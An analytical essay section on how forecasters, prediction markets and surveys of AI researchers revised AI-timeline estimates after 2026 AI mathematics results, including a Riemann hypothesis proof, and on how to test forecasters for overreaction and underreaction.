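The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 offers a rare chance to check dated forecasts against a major AI milestone. According to Mowshowitz, the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s as recently as July and near 2035 just before the announcement. Häggström adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. AI forecasters did no better, and in a test Mowshowitz describes, Claude gave a proof within 40 days a 0.05% chance and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

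If the hazard rate is constant, a median nine years away implies a 7% chance within a year and about 0.8% within 40 days. Claude's answer was therefore much more confident than the crowd's. One surprise is not enough to show that the crowd's 7% was wrong, since events with a 7% chance do happen.

OpenAI's results in September and October, which included a solution to one Millennium problem and progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself, were signs that a proof might be close. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the evening before the announcement asked whether a proof was still several years off. He warned against being sure of that, because AI had already proved a partial result about where the relevant zeros can lie. The Metaculus forecast had also moved at least several years earlier since July. Forecasters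 were revising in the right direction, but not nearly far enough to expect a proof in 2026.

Part of that delay may come from the platform. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real views were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Suppose five users forecast 2042, 2043, 2044, 2046 and 2050 in July. In October, the first two see new results and move to 2030, while the others don't log in. The median is still 2044, even though everyone who updated moved by at least twelve years. When the other three log in after a November headline and also choose earlier dates, the median drops suddenly, and November's news seems to have caused a revision that was due in October. Stale forecasts can make a crowd look slow and make its revision look like a response to the wrong milestone. To avoid both errors, researchers should compare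 only forecasts that users have recently confirmed or changed.

It is unclear whether the proof changed forecasts of general AI, or by how much. Häggström took it as evidence that AI may be good enough at AI research to begin improving itself within months. But he had already been writing about very short timelines, so his post doesn't show how much, if at all, the proof changed his forecast. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, but in response to METR's report on research at Anthropic.

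Separating the effect of the proof would require the same people's probabilities for a fixed date, recorded shortly before and after 20 November. Even that comparison would include the effects of other news. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day.

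### The market on P versus NP

The price of a related contract, on someone settling the P versus NP problem before 2028, did rise sharply. It went from 5% to more than 50% within about a week, which multiplies the odds by at least 19. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can always find one quickly too.

Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, but he did not think all the new prices were too high. He considered a 16% chance of a verified solution in the remaining 37 days of 2026 too high, and the prices for several later deadlines too low. He had no strong opinion about the new price for 2028, and thought the original 5% had been too low. If a sensible starting price had been 20%, for example, a rise to 50% would have multiplied the odds by only 4. Some of what looks like an overreaction to news may therefore be the correction of an earlier mistake.

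By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, the move alone amounts to 0.20, more than four times the total of 0.0475 that a question starting at 5% should average before it is settled. But people noticed this market because it moved so much, and among hundreds of markets, a few will make such jumps even if every price is sound.

The proofs of Valiant's conjecture, which came three days after the Riemann proof, could also have contributed to the jump. Herbst (2026) notes in *167 Years, Then a Week* that computer scientists have treated this conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. It is much closer to the subject of the contract than the distribution of prime numbers is. Comparing prices on 19, 22 and 25 November would roughly show how much each result contributed. Without that comparison, we can't treat the jump as the market's factor for the Riemann hypothesis.

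### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Repeated surveys give a longer record. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, compared a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers with their own from 2019. Both surveys covered human-level AI and specific milestones. Sarma and colleagues report the results of two later rounds.

| Year of survey | Date with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Years away |
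|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

Researchers surveyed in 2019 gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones than those surveyed in 2016. The date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for doing well in the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. These dates moved earlier even though the 2019 survey used a stricter standard. It required someone to achieve the milestone publicly, whereas the 2016 survey required only that a leading laboratory be able to achieve it within a year.

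The date for human-level AI nevertheless stayed almost the same, although the 2019 definition was easier to meet. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, it moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation in 2019 between people's dates for the milestones and their dates for human-level AI. Many respondents apparently did not treat the milestones as evidence about when human-level AI would arrive. That would be reasonable if they thought writing a bestselling novel or reaching a contest score had little to do with doing every job, but few surveys ask people why they separate the two.

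In the 2023 round, the median for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Measured from the date of each survey, the revisions were proportionally similar, shortening the remaining wait by 37% and 35%. Researchers may have been responding correctly to a surprising year, or they may have been catching up on evidence from several earlier years. The medians aren't enough to show which explanation is right. Sarma and colleagues warn that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the revision for human-level AI.

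Some of the milestones have now occurred, so the forecasts can be checked more directly. In 2016, the researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would beat the human benchmark on Atari video games by late 2033. In 2019, they moved this date to 2024, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the benchmark in March 2020, about six months after the survey. Their 2016 date for AI beating top poker players was mid-2021, and it happened in July 2019.

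The 2016 forecasts implied that about 3.9 of the milestones would occur by the start of 2022, and only these two did. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and one occurred. Both results are within the range that chance would allow. The two cases alone suggest that the researchers expected progress to be too slow because a list of milestones reached by 2022 leaves out every milestone that is running late. Such a list makes forecasters look too cautious even if they are well calibrated. Judging forecasters by the Riemann hypothesis and the olympiad gold alone has the same problem. A fair test has to include the advances that people expected by now but that haven't happened.

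### What the expert panel expected in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same panel repeatedly, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different groups. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that implies about a 6% chance in the first year. OpenAI's AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after the report.

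Forecasters had underestimated AI progress in mathematics before. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) noted after the medals that in its 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given an AI olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance and domain experts had given it 8.6%. As in Christiano's bet, the outcome favors the experts over the superforecasters, here by a likelihood ratio of 3.7, but only on that one question.

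The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematics results. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

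These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Someone who held the median expert's views would give it a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. The experts' upper quartile was 2065, so their overall median would be around 2057.

The panel gave dates for AGI under this definition for the first time in this round, so there are no earlier dates to compare them with. But the round did repeat a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The averages rose only slightly, but 15% of participants moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level. People revised in opposite directions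 after nine months of the same public news, although some of the changes may just be the instability found in the conditional trees study when people answered the same question twice.

The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon was tested almost immediately. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a skilled human 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

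The experts' forecast assumed a doubling time of about seven months. With the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was using that spring, the horizon would have reached more than six hours by the end of the year. The experts also gave 2030 as their median date for eight-hour tasks, so they expected about 1.2 doublings in the rest of 2026 and then another 1.2 over three years or more. Medians from different questions needn't describe any one person's view, and some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown. Still, anyone who held both forecasts in April should have written down those reasons, because one new model accounted for most of the year's expected growth in less than three weeks.

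### Too little, too much or too late

The volunteers in Augenblick and Rabin's data revised too much, while forecasts about AI and mathematics seem to have moved too late. The same people could make both errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Edwards's students fit the pattern of underreacting to strong evidence, since they combined many reports into odds that were much too cautious.

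Timeline forecasters see a lot of weak evidence, such as product launches, benchmark records and other people's essays. Strong evidence is rarer. If the finding carries over to AI timelines, forecasters should make smaller revisions after an ordinary model release and larger ones after something like the October mathematics results. Nobody has shown that it does. The researchers in the experiment controlled how informative each signal was, whereas timeline forecasters often can't tell which evidence is strong.

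Forecasters can check their own records for both errors if they record the probability of AGI by the same fixed date at each revision. The next revision should average zero, whatever the last one was. If small revisions tend to reverse, the forecaster is overreacting to minor news. If large revisions tend to continue in the same direction, the forecaster is reacting too little to major news, or too late. Dai and colleagues ran a related check on 2,088 events in their Polymarket data. The average price in the day after an event was within one percentage point of the average in the day before, whether the market had started high or low. A timeline forecaster who revises four times a year would need many years to collect enough data, so groups such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are better placed to run the test. Such groups would need to ask for the probability of AGI by the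 same few dates in every round.
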